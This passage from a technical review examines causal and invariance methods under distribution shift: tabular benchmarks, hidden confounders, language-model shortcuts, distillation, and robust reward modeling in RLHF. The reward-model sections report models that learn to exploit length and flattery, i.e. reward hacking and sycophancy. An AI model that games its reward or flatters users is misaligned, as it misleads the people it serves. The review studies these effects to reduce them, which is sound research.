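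The original TableShift experiments had a similar result. According to *Predictors from causal features do not generalize better to new domains* (2024), an earlier version of Nastl and Hardt's paper, methods including IRM and V-REx narrowed the accuracy gap between environments only by becoming less accurate in the training environments. Similarly, no method had consistently beaten ERM on images in the DomainBed experiments.

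Nastl and Hardt also tried to find the causes automatically. Invariant causal prediction (ICP) was practical on six tasks. It found no invariant set of variables in four and no causes in a fifth. For unemployment, it returned two variables: whether the person had worked in the last week, and the person's relationship to the head of the household. Nastl and Hardt regard the first as an effect of unemployment and the second as neither a cause nor an effect. The PC algorithm, a classic method based on tests of conditional independence, returned causes in only four of 14 tasks. For diabetes, the only cause it returned was high blood pressure, which Nastl and Hardt had labelled anti-causal.

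These failures may reflect the limits of causal discovery more than the value of knowing the causal structure. *The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly of Markov Boundary* (2026) used simulated tables to test models restricted to the outcome's Markov boundary, the smallest set of variables that makes all the others uninformative about the outcome. This set normally consists of the direct causes, the direct effects and the other causes of those effects. Models given only the true boundary often predicted substantially better, especially when the table had many irrelevant variables. But models given a boundary found by causal discovery rarely predicted better than models given the full table, partly because leaving out a useful variable and including a useless one harm predictions to very different degrees.

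### Does this contradict causal theory?

The minimax guarantee for causal predictors assumes that the table contains every direct cause and that the inputs can change in any way. Nastl and Hardt consider such assumptions unlikely to hold in data of this kind. In their simulations, using all the variables usually worked best, and using only the causal variables worked better only when the shift was large and affected anti-causal variables alone. They argue that it is now up to supporters of causal methods to find real datasets where these methods succeed.

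They add that social scientists rarely expect a causal effect to be the same everywhere. Smaller classes, for example, improved teaching outcomes in Tennessee but had much less effect in California. If effects vary like this, even a complete and correct list of causes would not give a stable predictor.

Nastl and Hardt also offer a simple argument for using all the variables. They say that if environments are reweighted versions of one another, with the same cases in different proportions, the most accurate classifier in one is also the most accurate in the others. This is true if the weights depend only on the inputs, because P(Y | X) then stays the same, or if the inputs determine the label, but it is not true in general. For example, the environments of Colored MNIST contain the same combinations of shape, colour and label in different proportions, yet the best classifier changes when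 the correlation between colour and label reverses.

Machlanski and colleagues examined three tasks in which the full table had its largest advantages: income, public health insurance and voting. Many of the variables labelled causal or arguably causal had the largest concept shifts. These included race and place of birth in the income task, and age, poor vision and cognitive difficulty in the insurance task. Many non-causal variables hardly shifted. Machlanski and colleagues conclude that either the labels are wrong or the tables leave out confounders, so the assumptions behind causal generalisation fail in these data.

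This is a reasonable criticism, but a large shift in one variable doesn't prove that its label is wrong. The relation between one cause and the outcome can also change when the other causes are distributed differently. For instance, people born in a particular state may earn more in New England than elsewhere because those who moved there have more education.

To show when causal predictors win, Machlanski and colleagues simulated data from

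y = ax + s(b·r) + noise,

where x is the causal variable, r holds the non-causal variables and s controls the shift. The training data have s = 1. As a simple case, suppose a = b = 1, r is a single variable independent of x, and r and the noise have variance 1. A regression on both variables learns x + r, and a regression on x alone learns x. Their squared errors are then

(s − 1)² + 1 with both variables, and s² + 1 with x alone.

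If s stays at 1, the predictor that uses r has an error of 1 and the causal predictor has an error of 2. If s reverses to −1, the errors are 5 and 2. The causal predictor is better only when s falls below ½, meaning that the relation between r and y has lost more than half its strength. This fits Nastl and Hardt's results if the non-causal relations in their datasets changed only mildly.

However, this simulation computes y from r, so r could equally well be a cause whose effect changes. The simulation therefore shows the benefit of leaving out an unstable variable, whether or not that variable is causal.

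### Hidden confounders and their proxies

In *When Shift Happens*, Reddy, Rubio-Madrigal and colleagues (2025) blame hidden confounders whose distribution changes between environments. This is plausible because a table of patient data may leave out diet, income or the quality of local hospitals.

In the earlier example of fertiliser and crop yields, the hidden confounder was soil quality. Suppose the table also records which weeds grow in each field. The weeds might not affect yield, but if they indicate soil quality, they are a proxy for the confounder, and yield will have a more stable relation to fertiliser and weeds together than to fertiliser alone. The hospital in the sepsis task may also be a proxy for a confounder.

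Reddy and colleagues simulated this with a hidden confounder U:

X := 0.3U + noise, Y := X − 2U + noise, each proxy := 0.1U + noise.

The mean of U is −2 in one training environment and 2 in the other, and 0 and 4 in the test environments. The error fell as the number of proxies increased, up to 20. The table gives the squared errors that follow from these equations if U has variance 1 within each environment and every noise term has variance 1.

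| Predictor | Test, mean of U = 0 | Test, mean of U = 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Causal coefficient of X | 5.0 | 69.0 |
| Least squares on X | 7.2 | 37.6 |
| Least squares on X and 20 proxies | 6.5 | 17.2 |

The true effect of X on Y is 1, but least squares on X alone gives a coefficient of about −1.07 in the pooled data. This coefficient still predicts Y better than the true effect does when the confounder U shifts a long way, because X also carries information about U. The proxies carry more of this information, but their advantage depends on whether they still track U in the new environment.

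Reddy and colleagues also give a general account in terms of mutual information, the average reduction in uncertainty about one quantity from knowing another. They break down the information that a prediction carries about the outcome into six terms:

- Conditional informativeness is the information that the features carry about the outcome within each environment. It counts in full.
- Label shift is what the environment reveals about the outcome. They add half of it.
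- Concept shift is what the environment still reveals about the outcome once the features are known. They subtract half of it.
- Feature shift is what the environment reveals about the features. They add half of it.
- Variation is what the environment still reveals about the features once the outcome is known. They subtract half of it.
- The residual is the information in the features that the final prediction fails to use. They subtract all of it.

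The halves appear because the formula averages two equivalent ways to account for the environment, one using label and concept shift and the other using feature shift and variation.

This breakdown is always valid. Reddy and colleagues also claim that the four shift terms cancel when a hidden confounder influences both the inputs and the outcome, and causation between the inputs and the outcome runs in only one direction. That leaves only conditional informativeness and the residual, so they recommend learning relations specific to each environment rather than enforcing a single invariant predictor.

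The cancellation does not hold in general. Suppose a risk factor has almost no effect on a disease, but a confounder gives 90% of people in one environment the risk factor and, independently, 90% of them the disease. In a second environment of equal size, both figures are 10%. The risk factor then carries almost no information about who is ill within each environment, but about 0.32 bits in the pooled data. The shift terms must account for the difference.

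Reddy and colleagues' measurements on real data also need caution. They report that the shift terms nearly cancel in many cases, but for seven of eight datasets they estimate a concept shift of between 1.9 and 2.1. These values are impossible, because a yes-or-no outcome has at most 1 bit of uncertainty. Finding several kinds of shift in a table is only indirect evidence of a hidden confounder, and they asked the language model GPT-4o to suggest what the confounders might be. The proxy explanation is more convincing than the general theory and doesn't depend on the cancellation. It is still an argument about invariance, because a good proxy makes the relation between the inputs and the outcome more stable.

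In *Scalable Out-of-Distribution Robustness in the Presence of Unobserved Confounders*, Prashant, Khatami and colleagues (2025) try to use hidden confounders directly, and report better results than existing methods on several benchmark tasks. According to Reddy and colleagues, the method trains a separate expert for each value of the confounder and assumes that every value in the new environment also occurred in training. The method would therefore not cover the simulation's shift to a mean of 4 if most of those values of U were new.

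### How badly did IRM do?

Reddy and colleagues compared a plain neural network with Group DRO and IRM on five TableShift tasks. They chose the settings by accuracy on validation data from the training environments. The table gives percent accuracy in the test environments.

| Task | Plain network | Group DRO | IRM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital readmission | 61.75 | 57.60 | 50.85 |
| Food stamps | 82.00 | 81.41 | 78.01 |
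| Diabetes | 83.22 | 82.90 | 43.48 |
| Income | 81.46 | 80.16 | 60.20 |
| Unemployment | 96.04 | 96.10 | 94.84 |
| Average | 80.89 | 79.64 | 65.48 |

IRM's average accuracy is 15 points below the plain network's, but more than half of this gap comes from diabetes, where IRM's accuracy had a standard deviation of 31.9 points over five runs. Its mean and standard deviation on that task are exactly what one would get if two runs had predicted that nobody had diabetes and three that everybody did. For food stamps, income and unemployment, the standard deviation was 0.00, which suggests that IRM gave everyone the same label in those tasks too. The same failure occurred in the independent version of Colored MNIST, where a large penalty made the network's output constant.

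The comparison therefore seems to measure failed training more than the accuracy of invariant predictors. Nastl and Hardt didn't test IRM on diabetes because the task lacks two large enough training environments. The figures still matter to someone choosing a method, since Reddy and colleagues tried 100 settings for each method and task, and the usual validation procedure did not find one that worked.

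The same calculation shows that the diabetes task is not very informative. Predicting that nobody has diabetes would be right about 87.3% of the time in training and 82.6% in the test, a drop of 4.7 points caused entirely by the higher rate of diabetes in the test data. The plain network's accuracy fell from 87.7% to 83.2%, and almost all of that drop could come from the same change in the diabetes rate.

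### Incomplete causes and larger shifts

Reddy and colleagues also compared the sets of variables, averaging accuracy in the test environments over eight tasks and five random settings.

| Method | Causal | Arguably causal | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boosted trees | 69.9 | 76.7 | 77.0 |
| Plain network | 69.7 | 73.8 | 73.3 |
| Group DRO | 69.6 | 73.5 | 72.3 |
| IRM | 61.2 | 63.0 | 64.9 |
| V-REx | 56.6 | 63.5 | 63.1 |

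Boosted trees gained 6.8 points when the arguably causal variables were added, and only 0.3 more when all the rest were added. Three of the five methods did slightly better without the remaining variables. The strict lists therefore seem to do worse mostly because they leave out probable causes, and causal theory does not recommend leaving those out. The results are much weaker evidence against using a complete set of causes, which none of these tables is likely to contain.

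For tables like these, and a shift between regions, schools or groups of people, using every variable is a better default than using only the few that are certain to be causes. The choice of model also matters, since boosted trees beat the plain network by 3.7 points when both used all the variables. *Boosting for Predictive Sufficiency* (Abbavaram, Verma and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up by the same group, reports that boosting works better under hidden confounding shifts than existing OOD methods do.

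This advice could fail when a non-causal relation depends on a policy that is about to change. Nastl and Hardt give the example of a 1990s model that predicted which pneumonia patients were likely to die, so that doctors could treat low-risk patients at home. In the hospital records, patients with asthma died less often than others because hospitals routinely sent them to intensive care. The pattern could hold in any new hospital with the same policy, so testing the model on other hospitals might not reveal a problem. But if doctors used the model to send asthmatic patients home, those patients would lose the treatment that had made them appear low-risk.

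## Invariance training in language models

Most invariance methods for language models use rewritten examples, because text has fewer exact symmetries than images or molecules. In the problem "Ana buys 3 pens at 2 euros each. How much does she pay?", rewording the question or renaming Ana should leave the answer at 6 euros. Changing the 3 to a 5 should change it to 10 euros, so the model should be equivariant to this change, not invariant. Replacing the pens with three 2-milligram tablets changes the subject but not the reasoning. Each style of wording, or each subject, can serve as an environment.

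A program can swap names and numbers reliably, but there is no formula for paraphrasing, so a designer can't build invariance to paraphrase into the weights as one can for rotations. Usually another language model has to write the paraphrases, and it may accidentally change the meaning.

### Sentence structure as a shortcut

The structure of a sentence can be a spurious feature, like the background of a photograph. In *Learning the Wrong Lessons*, Shaib, Suriyakumar and colleagues (2025) described structure as a sequence of parts of speech, such as adverb, verb, noun. They fine-tuned OLMo-2, an open language model, on 21,606 statements that linked pairs such as Paris and France. Each type of fact had its own structure, so statements about countries used a different sequence from statements about genres.

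They then changed the wording and measured how often the model completed the pair correctly. They also tried structures from other types of fact. The table gives the share of correct answers for the largest model (13 billion parameters).

| Change to the wording | Usual structure | Structure from another type of fact |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.94 | 0.40 |
| Synonyms | 0.93 | 0.42 |
| Antonyms | 0.93 | 0.56 |
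| Random words, same parts of speech | 0.13 | 0.24 |
| Paraphrase | 0.84 | 0.50 |

Substituting antonyms made no difference as long as the structure stayed the same, so the model was too invariant to meaning and not invariant enough to structure. But the training statements were deliberately vague, giving only an association between two things, so structure was one of the few clues to which fact was wanted. The experiment shows that a language model learns this shortcut when the data contain it, but it does not measure how often ordinary data contain it.

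Shaib and colleagues also looked for the shortcut in finished models, using instruction templates from a public training collection. For each example, they counted a template as familiar if the model answered correctly with it and unfamiliar if it did not. They then replaced words in the templates with synonyms. In judging the sentiment of short texts, OLMo-2 with 7 billion parameters had an accuracy of 0.85 on familiar templates and 0.48 on unfamiliar ones. GPT-4o scored 0.69 and 0.36, and Llama-4 Maverick scored 0.33 on both.

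This comparison is biased, because a template that has already worked will probably work again after a synonym swap, whatever made it work the first time. The samples also look tiny, since GPT-4o-mini's scores on this task are all multiples of an eighth or a ninth, which would fit eight or nine cases per group. Shaib and colleagues call the GPT-4o and Llama-4 results speculative, because they could not confirm that those models had trained on the templates. They tested no reasoning models, and much stronger models have since replaced all the ones they tested, so the scores are weak evidence about current systems.

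### Aligning gradients across subjects

Cheng, Dai and Sun (2026), in *Invariant Gradient Alignment for Robust Reasoning Distillation*, try to make a model's reasoning independent of the subject. Distillation trains a small student model on worked solutions from a larger teacher. Their student was LLaMA-2-7B, a model from 2023, and their teacher was GPT-4.5. Their method is not the IGA penalty described earlier, although both compare gradients. It works as follows:

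1. The teacher extracts the logical structure of a problem, as a graph of which statements depend on which.
2. It writes four problems with that structure, in mathematics, medicine, law and science, and solves each one.
3. The training program computes the student's gradient on each of the four problems, then the average and variance of the gradient for each weight.
4. It multiplies each average by exp(−τ · variance), with τ = 0.5, so weights change less where the subjects disagree.
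5. It compresses the result into an adapter, a pair of thin matrices whose product is added to a frozen weight matrix.

In the chess book example, the gradients were (4, 0, 1) and (0, 4, 1), with an average of (2, 2, 1). The variances are (4, 4, 0), so the multipliers are (0.14, 0.14, 1) and the update is (0.27, 0.27, 1). This mask only shrinks the two shortcuts, whereas the AND-mask would have removed them.

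The table gives percent accuracy on the shifted test data. Pareto gradient surgery, the strongest baseline, searches for an update that works for all four subjects.

| Training | ARB | LogiQA 2.0 | ReClor | MATH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 65.1 | 61.2 | 70.3 | 58.4 |
| IRM | 69.1 | 64.3 | 72.7 | 60.8 |
| Pareto gradient surgery | 73.2 | 69.3 | 76.5 | 65.8 |
| Four subjects, no mask | 75.1 | 70.4 | 78.4 | not reported |
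| Full method | 79.4 | 74.8 | 82.1 | 71.6 |

The main reported gain is 14.3 points over ERM on ARB, a set of graduate-level problems, but the mask accounts for only about 4 of those points. The rest is hard to explain because Cheng and colleagues describe the ERM baseline as using all four versions of every problem. That should make it nearly the same as the method without the mask, yet the baseline scored about 9 points lower on average.

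They also chose most of the distribution shifts. For ARB, they withheld law and biology from training, and for MATH, they trained on subjects such as algebra and tested on others such as geometry. Only ReClor, a set of law and business school admission questions, has an official split. The rewritten training problems included law, biology and geometry, so the student model had already seen some material from the withheld subjects.

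There are two other reasons to treat the gain from the mask as weak evidence until somebody reproduces it. First, the mask depends on the absolute size of the gradients, and the published algorithm has no step that rescales them. If the gradient for a 4,096 × 4,096 weight matrix has a total length of 1 in every subject, the average variance per weight is at most 6 × 10⁻⁸ and a typical multiplier is 0.99999997, so it is unclear how the mask could have had much effect. Second, three of the changes that Cheng and colleagues tested lowered accuracy by exactly the same amount on three different benchmarks (2.1, 3.2 and 5.8 points), which is surprising when repeated runs varied by about half a point.

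In the same study, when versions of the same problem could appear in both the training and test data, accuracy rose by about 10 points and the student outscored its teacher on all three benchmarks tested. Evaluations that use rewritten problems should therefore keep all versions of a problem in the same dataset.

### Editing what a multimodal model knows

Knowledge editing changes a particular answer in a trained model without retraining it. The model should still give the new answer when the question is reworded, but its answers to unrelated questions should stay the same. *Generalizable Multimodal Large Language Model Editing via Invariant Trajectory Learning* (Su, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model that learns to interpret a tabby cat's reflection in a mirror. The model should also understand an orange cat's reflection, but should not look for reflections whenever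 it counts cats.

The ODEdit method adds a three-part objective to an existing editor. The first part makes the new answer likely, the second penalises changes in the model's output on unrelated prompts, and the third uses the MMD penalty to bring the internal features of the original and reworded prompts closer together. A further penalty, adapted from IRM, measures how sharply this combined loss responds to changes in a classifier that represents the environment. A small auxiliary network sets the strength of this penalty during training.

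Su and colleagues added ODEdit to four editors and tested them on MMEdit, a benchmark designed by others, using two older models that take images and text. Of the 64 scores they report for single edits, 48 improved, 6 stayed the same and 10 got worse. Most changes were small. With the UniKE editor and the BLIP2-OPT model, accuracy on reworded questions about images rose from 87.2% to 89.3%. After ten edits in a row, the gain was larger, from 76.6% to 81.3%.

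Most of this benefit seems to come from matching reworded prompts. Without that matching, accuracy on reworded questions was 86.6%, slightly below UniKE alone, even with the IRM-style penalty still in place. ODEdit also takes its rewordings from the benchmark's training set, so the test covers a kind of change the editor was already trained on. Using ODEdit with another editor, MEND, more than doubled the memory needed.

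### Reward models that ignore length and flattery

Spurious correlations are especially troublesome in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a common way to train chat models. People compare pairs of answers, and a reward model learns to give each answer a score r that predicts their choices:

P(answer 1 preferred) = σ(r₁ − r₂), where σ(t) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵗ).

The language model is then trained to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. If people tended to choose longer answers, the reward model may reward length itself, and the language model will learn to write longer answers. Training itself therefore causes a distribution shift towards answers the reward model overrates.

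Agreeing with the user is another such feature. *One Bias After Another* (2026) tested five reward models on questions where they scored the correct option highest when the user made no suggestion. All five still showed a significant bias towards options the user suggested, although the four newer models did much better than the oldest.

*Beyond Reward Hacking* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) applies Veitch and colleagues' two penalties to reward models, with length or flattery as the attribute to ignore. One penalty compares all the answers, while the other compares chosen answers only with other chosen answers and rejected answers only with other rejected answers.

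To test for flattery, they planted the phrase "Yes, you are right." in 80% of the chosen answers and 20% of the rejected ones. They then trained a language model with each reward model and sampled 50 answers to each test prompt. With an ordinary reward model, all 50 answers contained the phrase for 92.7% of prompts. The overall penalty reduced this share to 62.6%, and the separate comparison reduced it to 19.8%. Veitch and colleagues' theory predicts this order, because whether an answer was chosen determined how likely it was to contain the phrase.

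However, the user's suggestion in these prompts was always correct, so "Yes, you are right" was a true reply. The experiment shows that the penalty can remove a planted phrase, but not that it stops a model from agreeing with false claims.

Wang and colleagues got mixed results when they filtered collections of reviews so that positive sentiment always appeared with a particular topic, such as food. On restaurant reviews, the separate comparison raised accuracy from about 70% to 98%. On film reviews, it lowered accuracy from about 74% to 59%, while the overall penalty raised it to 88%. The large gains are partly due to a weak baseline, since 70% is low for telling positive reviews from negative ones.

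These penalties require a list of the features to ignore. Srivastava, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics*, instead ask a language model to list what makes an answer good, such as accuracy and relevance. Their method, Crome, adds two kinds of pairs to the training data:

- An answer and a rewritten version that is better or worse in one of these respects. The reward model learns to prefer the better one.
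- Two answers paired with an unrelated question. Neither answers it, so the reward model learns to score them equally, whatever their length or style.

For the second kind, the loss is −½[log σ(Δ) + log σ(−Δ)], where Δ is the difference between the two scores. It is smallest when Δ = 0. A reward model could minimise this loss by recognising irrelevant answers and giving them all the same score, while still preferring longer relevant answers to shorter ones, so the tests on ordinary questions are needed to check for this.

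Srivastava and colleagues used RewardBench, a standard test of reward models, and reWordBench, which alters RewardBench's examples in ways that should not affect the ranking, such as paraphrasing or adding irrelevant text. Other researchers designed both tests, but reWordBench was not public, so Srivastava and colleagues had to reconstruct it. RRM is an earlier method that also adds comparisons with answers to other questions. The table gives percent accuracy when an open model, Gemma-3-27B, wrote Crome's extra examples.

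| Reward model | RewardBench | reWordBench | Drop in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 80.6 | 60.0 | 20.6 |
| RRM | 82.5 | 64.7 | 17.9 |
| Crome | 85.2 | 67.9 | 17.3 |

This is better evidence than a test on planted phrases, because Crome never trained on these alterations. But Crome lost almost as much accuracy as RRM when the inputs changed, so most of its advantage over RRM comes from higher accuracy in general. Crome also did worse than RRM on the hardest chat questions in three of six comparisons, by up to 3.3 points.

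A third approach tries to separate the features inside the reward model. *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) splits the model's internal representation into a causal part, which alone determines the reward, and a non-causal part. A second network is trained to predict people's choices from the non-causal part, and training removes from that part any information that helps with this prediction. The paper reports better accuracy than earlier methods on mathematics and dialogue, and less sensitivity to length and flattery.

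Yet it is unclear why this should remove length from the reward. If length predicts people's choices in the training data, the second network can use it, so training pushes length out of the non-causal part and perhaps into the causal one. Limiting how much information the causal part holds may help, but we cannot tell from choices alone which predictive features are spurious. *CoLD* (2025) avoids this ambiguity by specifying length as the feature to remove. It estimates how much the length of each step in a mathematical solution contributes to the score, then subtracts that amount.

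### When one bias replaces another

Suppressing one unwanted feature may lead the language model to exploit another. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, trained a small Llama model with rewards that included penalties of different strengths on length. From no penalty to the strongest one:

- Average length fell from 204 to 170 tokens (word fragments).
- The confidence the model expressed rose from 0.80 to 0.84.
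- Accuracy on TriviaQA, a set of open-ended factual questions, fell from 0.56 to 0.41.
- Accuracy on multiple-choice questions did not change.

RLHF without the length penalty left confidence and factual accuracy at their original levels, so the penalty caused the damage, likely because expressions of doubt add length. But a length penalty rewards brevity, whereas a length-invariant reward would not depend on length.

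Lamparth and colleagues re-examined a published correction that aims for zero correlation between reward and answer length. Across all answers, it reduced the average strength of the correlation in five reward models from 0.32 to 0.04. But among answers to the same question, the four newer models now gave higher rewards to shorter answers, and in three of them this bias was stronger than the original one. This bias can coexist with a near-zero overall correlation because some questions need longer answers than others, so opposite correlations within and between questions can cancel out.

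They also prove that no score computed on a fixed set of test answers can always distinguish a successful correction from a harmful one, even if the true quality of every answer is known. The same correction can help one language model and harm another, because the two models start with different tendencies and so produce different answers after training. To tell whether a correction helps, researchers have to train the language model, or at least use the reward model to choose among its answers, and then check quality and other biases. None of the 30 published works that Lamparth and colleagues surveyed reported all of this. Twelve showed an improvement in quality without a reported decline elsewhere, so the missing evidence doesn't mean the corrections failed.

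### Does pretraining already supply the variety?

Pretraining exposes a language model to the same facts and arguments in many wordings, which might already provide the variety that invariance methods try to create. Su and colleagues found some support for this in their editing experiments. Before editing, the model's internal features were similar for original and reworded prompts. Editing with MEND made them less similar, while ODEdit mostly preserved this existing invariance.

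In Cheng and colleagues' experiments, variety in the training data also improved accuracy more than the invariance method did. Without the mask, training on four subjects instead of one raised accuracy by about 8 points, while adding the mask raised it by about 4. The variety was in the fine-tuning data, however, so this result is only indirect evidence about pretraining.

OLMo-2 had trained on about 3 trillion tokens before Shaib and colleagues fine-tuned it, yet it still learned to rely on sentence structure from 21,606 examples. Larger models were more accurate on paraphrases that kept the usual structure for that type of fact, with accuracy rising from 0.53 for the smallest model to 0.84 for the largest. When the original wording was put into a structure from another type of fact, the largest model did no better than the smallest (0.40 against 0.42). Reward models also start from pretrained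 language models, and they still learn from people's choices to favor long or flattering answers.

Broad pretraining may therefore give a model useful features, but later, narrower training may still favour the wrong ones, as happened with beards and hats in the image experiments. None of these language experiments varied the pretraining data while keeping the rest of the training fixed, so they cannot show how much more varied pretraining data would help. For a developer fine-tuning a model, varying the wording and subjects in the fine-tuning data is probably easier than relying on pretraining to correct a shortcut that those data reward.
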